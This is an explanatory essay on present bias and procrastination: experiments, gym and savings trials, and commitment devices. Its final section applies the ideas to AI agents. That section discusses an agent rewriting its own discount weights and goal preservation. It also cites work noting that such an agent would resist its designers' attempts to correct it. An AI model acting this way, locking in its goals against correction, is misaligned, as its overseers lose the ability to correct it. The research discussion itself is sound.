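Augenblick and Rabin asked participants to predict how many tasks they would choose when the work became immediate, then compared the predictions with their later choices. In one version of the paper, the individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias. If β is 0.83, the bias is 0.17, so someone who foresees 9–18% of it believes their β is about 0.97 to 0.98 (this belief is β̂).

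An error of that size is enough to cause endless delay in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. In the earlier example, the task costs 100 and yields 20 a day, with δ = 0.99. If β is 0.83, today's self values doing the task today at 1,543 and doing it tomorrow at 1,545, so it waits if it expects tomorrow's self to act. It expects this if β̂ is at least 0.842. The measured β̂ is well above that, so the agent waits every day and never does the task.

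This is the best direct evidence for naive delay, although it comes from one kind of work over a few weeks. People who are asked for predictions may try to make them come true, but that would make participants appear more foresighted than they are, so it can't explain why they appeared so naive.

People might also mispredict their behaviour for reasons unrelated to β. Augenblick and Rabin found evidence of projection bias, the tendency to assume that present feelings will last. In another effort experiment, Matthew Gibson and his co-authors studied how people responded to information about their own past choices. They rejected the hypothesis that present bias was the only source of inconsistency, and their results were consistent with optimism. A person who always expects next week to be quieter could repeatedly put off a task without being wrong about their preferences. The study also suggests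 that showing people their past choices can reduce procrastination, which is relevant to whether someone like Akerlof would learn from two hundred failed resolutions.

### A test that adds an opportunity to act

*Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) proposes a way to detect whether people foresee their preference reversals without asking them for predictions. The researcher observes when a person does a task, adds another date on which they could do it, and checks whether they move the task to a different one of the original dates.

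In the cinema example, a person with a β of 1/2 must miss a film to write a report, and the films on the second, third and fourth Saturdays are worth 5, 8 and 13. The table shows when they would write the report if only some of those Saturdays were available.

| Saturdays available | Sophisticated person writes on | Naive person writes on |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | Third | Third |
| Second and fourth | Second | Second |
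| Second, third and fourth | Second | Fourth |

Suppose people can write on the second or fourth Saturday, and the researcher then adds the third. The naive person now plans to write on the third but ends up writing on the fourth, while the sophisticated person still writes on the second.

Suppose the second and third Saturdays are available, and the researcher adds the fourth. The sophisticated person sees that they would no longer write the report on the third, so they write it on the second. Freeman compares this to a professor extending an assignment deadline, which might lead a student with foresight to finish sooner.

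Freeman proves that adding a date on which the person could act but doesn't never makes a fully sophisticated person act later or a fully naive person act earlier. In the β–δ model, acting later because of such a date therefore shows that β̂ is above β, and acting earlier shows that β̂ is below 1. A partially naive person can show both effects. The result about sophisticated people also holds in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of costly self-control, so such a delay would be evidence against that model too.

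The test requires researchers to observe the same person, or very similar people, in both situations with nothing else changed, and those people must be tempted to wait. When experimenters tried it on Canadian students with a Greek transcription task, most did the work as soon as they could. About half of the choices were to work at once even when waiting would have meant fewer tasks, and 50 of the 82 students who finished were consistent in every test. This left few reversals from which to judge the students' foresight. The Canadian students had to do all the extra work on a single day, whereas the Berkeley students could move a few tasks at a time. The wish to get a job over with may outweigh present bias only when the extra work must all be done on one day.

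### Gym members who paid for visits they didn't make

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members on monthly contracts costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit. Ten-visit passes at $10 a visit would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership.

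These members may have overestimated how often they would go, as a naive agent would. But a sophisticated agent might also choose a monthly fee, because removing the charge for each visit makes it easier to go. Other papers therefore cite the study for different purposes. *Procrastination and Impatience* cites it among studies of people who put things off to their own detriment, while Abbring and colleagues cite it as an example of treating demand for commitment as evidence of foresight.

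Members' cancellation behavior is harder to explain by foresight. Those with monthly contracts paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, so members had to cancel to leave, and they could always put that off. On average, contracts ended more than two months after the member's last visit.

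A small inconvenience could cause such a delay. At $70 a month, each day's delay costs a member about $2.30. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a naive and patient member with a β of 0.83 would put off cancelling indefinitely if avoiding the trouble seemed worth more than about $11. The evidence favours naivety, but some members may have forgotten about the contract or still hoped to return. The delay also need not be endless, since some members did cancel.

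### When sophisticated participants acted later

The theory predicts that a naive person will never do an unpleasant task earlier than a sophisticated person with the same preferences. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested this in an experiment at Royal Holloway, a British university, and found the opposite.

In an experiment by Cerrone and Lades, students had to put letters into envelopes on one of three successive Tuesdays. There were 20 letters on the first Tuesday, which took about ten minutes, 35 on the second, and 60 on the third, which took about half an hour. Whichever day they chose, students received £8 one week after the last Tuesday. Cerrone and Lades measured each student's β from choices about money. They classed students with a β below 0.95 as sophisticated if they admitted to delaying "things that should be done in a timely manner",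 and as naive if they didn't.

Of the 18 naive students, 72% did the task on the first Tuesday, compared with 39% of the 31 sophisticated ones. Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains the difference. Repeated procrastination might make people both aware of the problem and more likely to procrastinate again. Of the sophisticated students, 97% said they had put something off in the past four months, compared with 56% of the naive ones.

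If that is right, knowing about one's present bias is not enough to overcome it. But the theory requires the two groups to have the same preferences, and the sophisticated students had an average β of 0.65, against 0.75 for the naive ones. The statistical comparisons didn't adjust for this difference. The measure of β also relied on choices about money, and it classed more students as biased towards the future than towards the present. Half the students it classed as consistent missed the first Tuesday, although waiting meant more work for the same pay. Some may have been busy that day, or the measure may have misclassified them.

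With the Tuesdays numbered from 1 to 3, the students classed as naive expected on average to do the task at 1.39 and did it at 1.44. A naive procrastinator should expect to act early and then act late, but these students predicted their behaviour almost exactly, so many of them may have been right to deny being procrastinators. A better test would compare people with the same present bias in effort and judge their foresight from predictions about a different task.

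## Evidence on who accepts commitment devices and whether they work

Whether people accept a commitment device is an unreliable sign of whether they foresee their own present bias. Economists have often inferred foresight from acceptance and a lack of it from refusal, because in theory only people who at least partly foresee their bias have a reason to accept. But people can accept a device without understanding what it will do to them, and people who foresee their bias can refuse one because it would do them more harm than good.

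### What a deadline is worth

In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson asked why people so rarely buy commitment outside experiments. His agent must do a task once. The effort required, c, varies randomly from day to day, and the agent learns each day's c only that morning. It loses L for every day the task stays undone, and δ is 1. Before the first day, the agent can either bind itself to do the task on day 1, whatever the effort, or leave its later selves free to decide. It can't write a contract that excuses it on busy days, because nobody else can observe how busy it is.

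Let V be the expected total of effort and losses if the later selves decide. A self that waits will lose L and then expect to pay V, and it discounts both by β. It therefore does the task only if c is no higher than

c* = β(L + V).

Present bias lowers this cut-off, so the agent waits for an easier day than it should. Before day 1, all the effort is in the future, so the agent compares V with the average effort of doing the task on day 1.

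Laibson sets β at 0.7 and the average effort at $20, roughly an hour's pay. He sets L at $5, which is about what a household earning $60,833 loses each day by not joining a pension plan with a typical employer match. In his main example the effort is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and the agent prefers freedom. The table gives illustrative solutions to his equation for this case and for one in which the effort varies less.

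| Agent | Expected total cost, effort $0–40 | Expected total cost, effort $15–25 |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias, free to choose | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Sophisticated, free to choose | $15.97 | $23.07 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.85), free to choose | $16.20 | $28.15 |
| Fully naive, free to choose | $16.29 | $31.25 |
| Any agent, bound to day 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

When the effort varies widely from day to day, present bias costs the sophisticated agent only 97 cents, because it still does the work on a fairly easy day. A deadline would cost it about $4 by making it work on hard days too. When the effort varies less, the sophisticated agent gains little by waiting, and the deadline saves it $3.07.

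Laibson then supposes that setting up the contract costs $5, including the trouble of arranging it. The sophisticated agent now refuses the contract in both cases. With effort between $0 and $40, the deadline is never worth more than about $2, whatever L is. At a price of $5, Laibson finds demand only when the effort hardly varies or when the effort and the daily loss are both very large.

Partial naivety reduces demand further. In the right-hand column, the agent with a β̂ of 0.85 expects to pay $20.72 without a deadline, so it would pay only 72 cents for a deadline that would save it $8.15. The fully naive agent would pay nothing for a deadline that would save it $11.25.

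Laibson concludes that people demand commitment only in special cases, though he expects some to accept devices that are free or nearly free. He notes that in Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment, commitment was popular when it was free but not when participants had to pay for it. His calculation concerns a single chore, and commitment could be worth more against a daily temptation such as alcohol.

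### Trials with savings, cigarettes, wages and drink

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, ran one of the first large field trials. A bank in the Philippines offered some of its clients an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% of them accepted. Women whose answers to questions about money showed a preference reversal were more likely to accept, as the theory of sophisticated agents predicts. After a year, the offer had raised savings by 81% on average.

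That average came from a small number of active savers. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) points out that half of the 202 people who opened an account never paid in anything after the first 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within the year.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months, then took a nicotine test, and the money went to charity if they failed. About 11% signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points, so if it affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 points. But John reports that 66% of those who signed failed the test, losing an average of 277 pesos. Those who passed had deposited an average of 1,080 pesos. Larger stakes may have helped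 them quit, or people who were confident of quitting may have staked more.

In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied data-entry workers in India paid by the amount they entered. The workers could set themselves a daily target and accept a lower pay rate if they missed it, with no bonus for reaching it. No one without a self-control problem would want this contract, yet workers chose it about a third of the time. Offering it raised output by about 2% overall. Workers whose output rose most as payday approached, a sign of present bias in effort, chose the contract more often and gained more from it.

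*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach 2019) reports a three-week study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most gave up a substantial sum of money to receive payments that depended on being sober. When Schilbach assigned these payments at random, the drivers drank less during the day, though not less overall, and saved about 50% more. Laibson treats this as an exception to the rule that people seldom pay much for commitment. The drivers faced the same temptation every day and knew it well, unlike an office worker who has a single form to fill in.

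People can want commitment without expecting their willpower to fail. In the laboratory experiments in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often committed themselves to pursuing a larger reward that required effort or waiting, and they earned more as a result. A model in which people commit to maximise their motivation fitted these choices better than one in which they commit to guard against failures of willpower.

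### Deadlines that students set themselves

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let one class of executives studying at MIT choose binding deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Most students chose dates before the last day of term for at least some papers, even though choosing the last day for all three would have kept the most freedom. Another class had to meet evenly spaced deadlines and earned higher grades. The classes were not randomly assigned, so they also ran an experiment in which 60 students proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with imposed weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with only a final deadline.

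Students therefore wanted deadlines and benefited from them, but didn't set them as well as the researchers did. The groups in the proofreading experiment were small, and later studies have not always found the same benefit. Bisin and Hyndman's students also strongly wanted to set their own deadlines, but the deadlines did not make them more likely to finish their tasks.

### Savers who choose too small a penalty

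When people can set their own penalty, they need to know how large it must be to make them follow through. Suppose a weekly deposit feels like a sacrifice of 100 and brings a later benefit of 110, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. On the day of the deposit, the saver values the benefit at only 77. A penalty P for missing the deposit, also paid later, will make the saver deposit if 0.7 × (110 + P) is at least 100, so P must be about 33. A saver who wrongly believes their β is 0.85 calculates that a penalty of 8 is enough. They accept it, miss the deposit anyway, and are worse off than if they had never signed.

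John argues that even slight naivety has this effect, because a saver who picks the smallest penalty that seems sufficient will always pick one slightly too small. In this illustration, someone who believes their β is 0.71 chooses a penalty of 31 and defaults, whereas a fully sophisticated saver chooses 33 and pays in.

She tested the idea with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. All of them received a savings plan and an ordinary account. A randomly chosen half could also open an account that required fixed regular deposits and charged a penalty for default. They set the penalty themselves, and it went to charity. Another quarter could instead open an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues studied, which restricted withdrawals but required no deposits. The remaining quarter were offered nothing more.

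Take-up was 27% for the regular-deposit account and 42% for the restricted one. By the dates people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, the control group had saved 27 pesos. The offer of the regular-deposit account had raised average bank savings by 585 pesos, about four times the 148-peso increase from the offer of the restricted account. But 55% of the people who opened the regular-deposit account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

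Eighty per cent had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed. Nearly everyone either stopped paying in right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan, whereas defaults caused by bad luck would have been spread over the life of the plan. People whose survey answers suggested they were aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. Their lower sign-up rate contradicts the usual assumption that foresight leads people to accept commitments. John also found some support for two other explanations, over-optimism about income and conflict within the household.

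### People who accept by mistake

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts to 1,248 people in an experiment on gym attendance. The contracts penalised people for missing a target and gave them no financial advantage for meeting it. Many accepted a contract to go more often, and attendance rose. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often.

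A self-control problem can't easily explain why someone would want both. People who chose both may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt some pressure to say yes to the researchers. Such errors can create considerable apparent demand. Suppose a free contract makes everyone who accepts it $2 worse off, but people misjudge its value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $4. About 31% will accept it. If it costs $4, only about 7% will. Demand that disappears at a small price could therefore reflect mistakes as well as the small gains in Laibson's model.

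Acceptance had little relation to how time-inconsistent people were or believed themselves to be. Making participants more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. In Laibson's model, where deadlines can't be broken, greater awareness can only make a deadline more attractive. But people can break a gym contract and pay the penalty, so someone who learns that they overestimate their future attendance has a reason to decline the contract, like John's more self-aware savers.

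Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently. Brodeur (2024) confirmed all of their main results in a reproduction, which checks the analysis but doesn't show whether other gym members would behave the same way. The evidence from workers and rickshaw drivers in India is a reason not to generalise too far, since demand for commitment among the workers was associated with a measured self-control problem.

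### A payment schedule that few borrowers chose

Trials of voluntary commitment devices usually can't show how the device would have affected the people who refused it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that could. It ran in 2012 at six branches of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. Borrowers left gold jewellery as security and could repay the loan with interest at any time within about three months. If they failed, they lost the jewellery and anything they had already paid, which happened with 44% of loans.

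The researchers designed an alternative contract with three monthly payments and a late fee of 2% of the payment due. Each day, a computer selected which terms a branch would offer: the standard contract, the monthly contract, or a choice between the two. When borrowers could choose, 11% took the monthly contract. That is at the bottom of the range in a list of 14 studies of penalty-based commitments, where take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%.

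Borrowers who had to use the monthly contract paid an average of 183 pesos (19%) less in interest, fees and lost jewellery, and were 7.7 percentage points less likely to default. Borrowers who had a choice paid only 12 pesos less. Those who would choose monthly payments had them in both groups, so the difference of 171 pesos must come from the 89% who would refuse. Dividing 171 by 0.89 gives them an average saving of 192 pesos each. This assumes the contract works equally well whether or not a borrower chooses it. The estimated saving for the 11% who accepted was too imprecise to compare because there were few of them.

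These borrowers apparently refused something that would have saved them money, and measured present bias didn't explain why. It did not predict who chose the monthly contract. Among refusers, the estimated saving was smaller for those classed as present-biased (87 pesos) than for the others (202 pesos), though the difference could be due to chance. This is a poor test of the theory because the measure came from hypothetical choices about money, which are weak evidence of present bias.

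Overconfidence fits somewhat better. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering the jewellery at 92%, and 72% said they were certain. Under the standard contract, 42% of those who were certain defaulted. Among refusers, those who were certain saved 216 pesos from compulsory monthly payments and the rest saved 46, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Certainty didn't predict take-up. A naive agent would also be too confident of repaying, so this overconfidence may partly be naive present bias, although measures of the two were almost unrelated in the survey.

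The penalty seems to have mattered. In other groups, borrowers promised to make the same monthly payments but faced no penalty fee. The promise had no detectable effect, even though a third of those given the option made it.

Lower financial costs don't prove that borrowers were better off. They had to find the money sooner, and if they borrowed it at the pawnshop's rate of 7% a month, the average saving would fall from 183 pesos to 107. Some may have found the deadlines stressful. DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that a borrower would need a discount rate above 1,000% a year for impatience alone to justify refusing the contract. They also note that the lender earns more from a default than from a repaid loan, which helps explain why no pawnshop in the city had offered one before.

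### Compulsory study bookings

Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity*, describe a similar approach to online learning in India, but without random assignment. Five weeks into a web-development course with 946 students, the platform began admitting students only during two-hour slots they had booked. Students could book up to two days ahead, and anyone who used a full slot earned an extra one the same day.

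Students booked 1,862 slots. They opened the course during 86.8% of them, though a little over a minute of activity was enough to count, and studied for at least half the time in 54.9%. Among the 180 students who made bookings and were active both before and after the change, average study days rose from 1.01 to 1.33 a week.

The 180 students exclude those who chose to give up when booking became compulsory, which would make the scheme look better than it was. The estimated effect was close to zero across all 810 students who had also taken an earlier course without bookings, though most of them had finished before the scheme began. The rise also shrank as more weeks of data came in, and the study didn't measure whether students learned more.

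It is also unclear how much commitment the scheme involved. Students made 87.5% of the bookings on the day of the slot, and someone who books a slot and starts at once isn't restraining a later self. Students kept 88.8% of same-day bookings, 73.6% of those made a day ahead and 62.5% of those made two days ahead. Present bias would produce this pattern, but so would unexpected events, and students made only 16 bookings two days ahead.

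Meenakshi V and colleagues contrast their scheme with a randomised trial in which Baker, Evans and Dee invited 18,043 online students to schedule their study time and found no improvement in persistence. Meenakshi V and colleagues suggest that scheduling works when it is binding, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. They propose a randomised comparison.

### Requiring people to decide

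Forcing people to decide is a milder kind of compulsion, because it leaves the choice to them. Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new employees to say, soon after joining, whether they wanted to join its pension plan. The company later switched to enrolling only those who applied. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had been required to decide. Those who had to apply took about 30 months to reach the same pattern of saving. The two groups were hired at different times, so other changes could have contributed, but the gap is large.

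A required decision works because it removes the option of acting tomorrow. The naive agent that keeps postponing the task costing 100 and yielding 20 a day would rather do it now than never, so it would act if today were its only chance. It doesn't have to know its own β, predict what any later self will do, or want a commitment device.

Automatic enrolment also overcomes procrastination, but it tends to leave people with the contribution their company picked. In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a decision is better when people are very prone to procrastinate and need different contributions. A good default may be better when most people need the same contribution or don't understand the choice.

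Someone needs the power to insist on a decision, and insisting can be wasteful. Suppose the employer in Laibson's example made everyone do the task on day 1. If the effort cost is between $15 and $25, this rule would save the fully naive agent $11.25. If the effort cost is between $0 and $40, the rule would leave even that agent $3.71 worse off, because an easier day was likely to come soon.

### Refusing a device and putting it off

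Low take-up is compatible with almost any degree of foresight. People refuse if they have no present bias, don't know they have it, or know but judge that a deadline would do them more harm than good. Acceptance is not much better as evidence, since it can come from error or from slight naivety that makes a weak penalty look strong enough. The pawnshop trial is more informative than a take-up rate because it measured what happened to people who would have refused. Their savings make it unlikely that most of them refused because they had nothing to gain financially, but don't show whether the cause was present bias or ordinary optimism.

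Outside trials, a present-biased person can also put off setting up a commitment device, because doing so is an unpleasant task with later benefits. Suppose a savings plan takes $5 worth of trouble to set up and the person believes it will then be worth v a day, for ever. Let β be 0.7, β̂ be 0.85 and δ be almost 1. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's condition, the person would rather leave the job until tomorrow if v is below about $2.14, and expects to do it tomorrow if v is at least about $0.88. If v is between these values, the person wants the plan and understands that they need it, but never sets it up.

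A fully naive person wouldn't want a commitment device, because they would think v was zero. A sophisticated person would set one up after a limited delay. Only a partially naive person can keep wanting one indefinitely without getting it. A researcher or bank clerk can end this delay by asking for an answer on the spot. But the pawnshop borrowers had to answer on the spot, and 89% of them still said no.

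## Whether a time-inconsistent agent would rewrite itself now, later or never

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial agent with time-inconsistent preferences, which need not be irrational, could have a good reason to change its own discount weights. The agent wants its later selves to weigh rewards as it does today, but it knows they won't. If it can easily rewrite itself, it can make them do so.

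Before the rewrite that Miller and Yampolskiy describe, the agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1+t). Afterwards, the weight is 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday and must choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday m is 1. The 16 is immediate, so its weight is 1/2 and it is worth 8. The 30 is a day away, so its weight is 1/3 and it is worth 10. The agent therefore waits for the 30. In general, t + m is the time between the rewrite and the reward, so the weight on a given date stays the same as the date approaches.

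The rewritten agent grows more patient as it ages. On the day of the rewrite, it gives tomorrow half the weight of today. A day later it gives tomorrow two-thirds the weight, and after 98 days, 99%. Monday's self wants this because it gives almost equal weight to any two neighbouring days in the distant future.

In the β–δ model the change is simpler. The agent sets β to 1 from tomorrow on. Today's self keeps its present bias, and every later self discounts exponentially.

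### Which discount weights stay consistent

Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that every consistent agent has weights of this frozen kind. They let the agent use a different set of weights at each age. Its plans stay the same in every possible environment if and only if each later self's weights are the first self's weights multiplied by a constant. Strotz's result about exponential discounting is the special case in which the weights depend only on delay.

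A constant multiplier doesn't change an agent's choices because it scales every option equally. But if two selves disagree about the relative weight of two dates, some pair of rewards will make them choose differently. Without the rewrite, for example, Monday's and Tuesday's selves choose differently between rewards of 16 and 30.

Some agents with weights of 1/(1+t) don't need to rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent discounts only because it might not survive to collect a reward. Its chance of surviving each day is a constant γ, and it considers every value of γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its weight on a reward t days away is the average of γ^t over those values, which is 1/(1+t). After surviving m days, it has evidence that γ is high, and its weight becomes (1+m)/(1+t+m). This is Miller and Yampolskiy's formula multiplied by a constant, so the agent makes the same choices as one that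 rewrote itself on the first day. Whether a hyperbolic agent will reverse its plans therefore depends on why it discounts as well as on the shape of its discount curve.

Consistent weights can still be bad. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about rewards in the present step and the next. It can claim a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it gets nothing. A sophisticated one claims the reward by the second step. An agent that froze its weights at the first step would also claim 2/3 at the second, but from the third step on it would care about nothing. Its first self would not object, because it never cared about those steps.

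Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in practice, presumably because most games don't reward waiting in this way.

### Preserving a goal by changing the code

The case for a rewrite seems to conflict with a well-known argument that intelligent systems won't change their goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an agent will try to preserve its utility function, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. The paper allows for rare exceptions, such as a system with very little money that accepts payment for promoting a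 marketer's products.

Miller and Yampolskiy build on a similar exception. An agent vulnerable to blackmail might give itself a visible dislike of giving in, because this would change how the blackmailer behaves. A time-inconsistent agent can likewise treat its later selves as other agents and change its preferences to influence what they do.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine Omohundro's argument mathematically. They show that an agent's attitude to rewriting itself depends on how it evaluates the future:

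- An agent that judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time has a reason to choose one that is easy to satisfy. If a chess program of this kind found a way to give every outcome the highest value, it would do so and could then stop trying to win.
- An agent that uses its current utility function but overlooks how a rewrite would affect its later choices is indifferent to rewriting itself. It might damage itself by accident.
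- An agent that uses its current utility function and foresees the effects will make only harmless changes. The chess program would see that a later self with nothing to gain from winning would play worse.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent discounts by a constant factor. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes the same assumption in proving that an agent which foresees the effects of a rewrite won't change its utility function or its discounting. Such an agent's later choices will match its present preferences if it leaves its code alone. But an agent with weights of 1/(1+t) has to change its code to get what it wants now, because otherwise its Tuesday self will take the 16. Omohundro's reason for preserving goals therefore gives this agent a reason to rewrite its discount weights.

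This applies only if the agent judges the future by its current weights. If it judged Tuesday's choice by Tuesday's weights, it would find nothing wrong with taking the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent can't prefer its future weights to its current ones, because any weights it preferred would already be its current ones. That holds if the utility function describes everything the agent wants, but Everitt and colleagues show that designers could build an agent that evaluates the future differently.

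Once the agent has frozen its weights, every later self agrees with them and has no reason to undo the change. This is a drawback if the agent froze the wrong weights. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that protects its current utility function will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

Mistakes during the rewrite could be worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents that don't always choose the best action. Such an agent might accept a rewrite that loses it a small amount ε in present terms. With a discount factor of γ, that loss can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the possible loss reaches 10 after about 230 steps and 100 after about 460, and 100 is the most the agent could ever get when each step is worth at most 1.

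This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues find no such growth when an otherwise perfect optimiser uses the wrong discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small changes in the weights from one age to the next cause little loss, as long as their total is small. Slightly wrong weights therefore seem less dangerous than carelessness about the rest of the rewrite.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

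Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first. Its creators may have prevented it from altering its goals. It may also be unwilling, either because its utility function directly penalises changes to itself or because the change would interfere with another goal. They compare this to someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes coming second to strangers, and who might keep that dislike because losing it would change too much of who they are.

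The agent could also bind a later self by limiting that self's intelligence or information, so that it defers to its predecessor's better judgement. But to prevent a reversal this way, the earlier self would have to specify what to do in every likely situation, and the less capable later self may make worse decisions about everything else. An agent might also have strategic reasons to wait.

An agent might also delay because a rewrite takes time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent that wants as much of the universe's resources as possible. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond spent on a rewrite would put some resources permanently out of reach, so the agent might put the rewrite off. But a later rewrite would also take a few nanoseconds, so waiting makes sense for a time-consistent agent only if it would lose less by rewriting later. If it would lose just as much, an agent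 that keeps waiting is procrastinating, as Akerlof did with his parcel.

Finally, the agent has to measure m. Under relativity, less time passes for an agent that travels close to the speed of light or sits near a black hole. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a later self bound by the clock could travel to change the reading. Two copies that started with the same preferences might also disagree after one returned from another solar system.

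This problem affects the hyperbolic rewrite more than the β–δ one. Once β is 1, the agent discounts exponentially and doesn't need to know how long ago it changed. For the hyperbolic agent, a small clock error changes the weights only slightly, and Lattimore and Hutter's result suggests that this would do little harm unless the errors built up.

### What is known of existing systems

According to Miller and Yampolskiy, an artificial agent whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. But Tětek and colleagues describe exponential discounting as a standard assumption in artificial intelligence, so designers often rule out the problem from the start.

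Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, studied hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Research on learning over several horizons has continued, for example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Miller and Yampolskiy knew of the 2019 paper but of no model in which an agent with time-inconsistent preferences could give something up to make them consistent.

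In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and various sums in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models', although the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

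Later studies disagree about how stable such answers are. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and found that 36 variations in wording had little effect on a measure of patience. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't respond in the expected way to changes in the delay and the extra reward for waiting. That study included small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, which may explain part of the difference.

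*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, and treats the shape of the discount curve as an open question. Asking models to reason step by step made a smaller model more present-biased and a larger one more patient.

In another test, models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive before the deadline, but a version of Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. A poor score on this test is a sign of weak reasoning about deadlines, whatever the model's discount rate.

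Even if a model's one-off answers fit a hyperbola perfectly, they wouldn't show that its preferences reverse over time, because they only describe how it ranks rewards from a single date. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent has weights of exactly 1/(1+t) on the day it rewrites itself, and so does an agent that is about to reverse its plans. The agent that is unsure of its chance of survival also starts with these weights. All three would give the same answers that day, but only the one that reverses its plans would later take the 16.

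To observe a reversal, researchers would have to record a model's ranking of two dated rewards, then ask the same model again when the earlier date arrived. The model would also need to know that time had passed and that the rewards were the same. Asking about "16 now or 30 tomorrow" in a separate conversation doesn't test for a reversal, because the model has no earlier plan to abandon.

A model's explanation of its choices also doesn't settle whether it discounts hyperbolically. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces one model's account of choosing between a smaller sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model took the earlier sum at 17 cents but not at 16, and described this pattern as the hyperbolic discounting often seen in people. An exponential agent with a weekly discount factor (δ) of 0.94 would have switched at the same point,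 because it would value the later payment at about 16.6 cents as of the earlier date.

These curves also don't show that a model wants to rewrite itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongly held preferences had reversed, but add that this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. A model could dislike such futures without noticing that its discounting was inconsistent or having any way to change it.

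### The rewrite as a task

A present-biased agent may put off removing its present bias, just as it may put off any other task that takes effort now and brings benefits later. Miller and Yampolskiy don't include this ordinary procrastination among their reasons for delay.

Suppose β is 0.8, δ is 0.99, and the agent faces a chore every day. The chore costs 180 immediately and brings later benefits worth 200 after ordinary discounting. Each day's self values those benefits at only 160, so it skips the chore. A rewrite costs 100 and would make every later self do the chore, a gain of 20 a day. The agent values rewriting itself today at 1,484 and rewriting itself tomorrow at 1,489, as with the earlier task that costs 100 and yields 20 a day.

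What the agent does depends on β̂, its belief about its later selves' β:

- If β̂ is above 0.9, the agent expects its later selves to do the chore without help. It thinks the rewrite would achieve nothing, so it never makes it.
- If β̂ is between about 0.842 and 0.9, the agent sees that it needs the rewrite, but it also expects tomorrow's self to carry it out. It waits every day and never makes the change.
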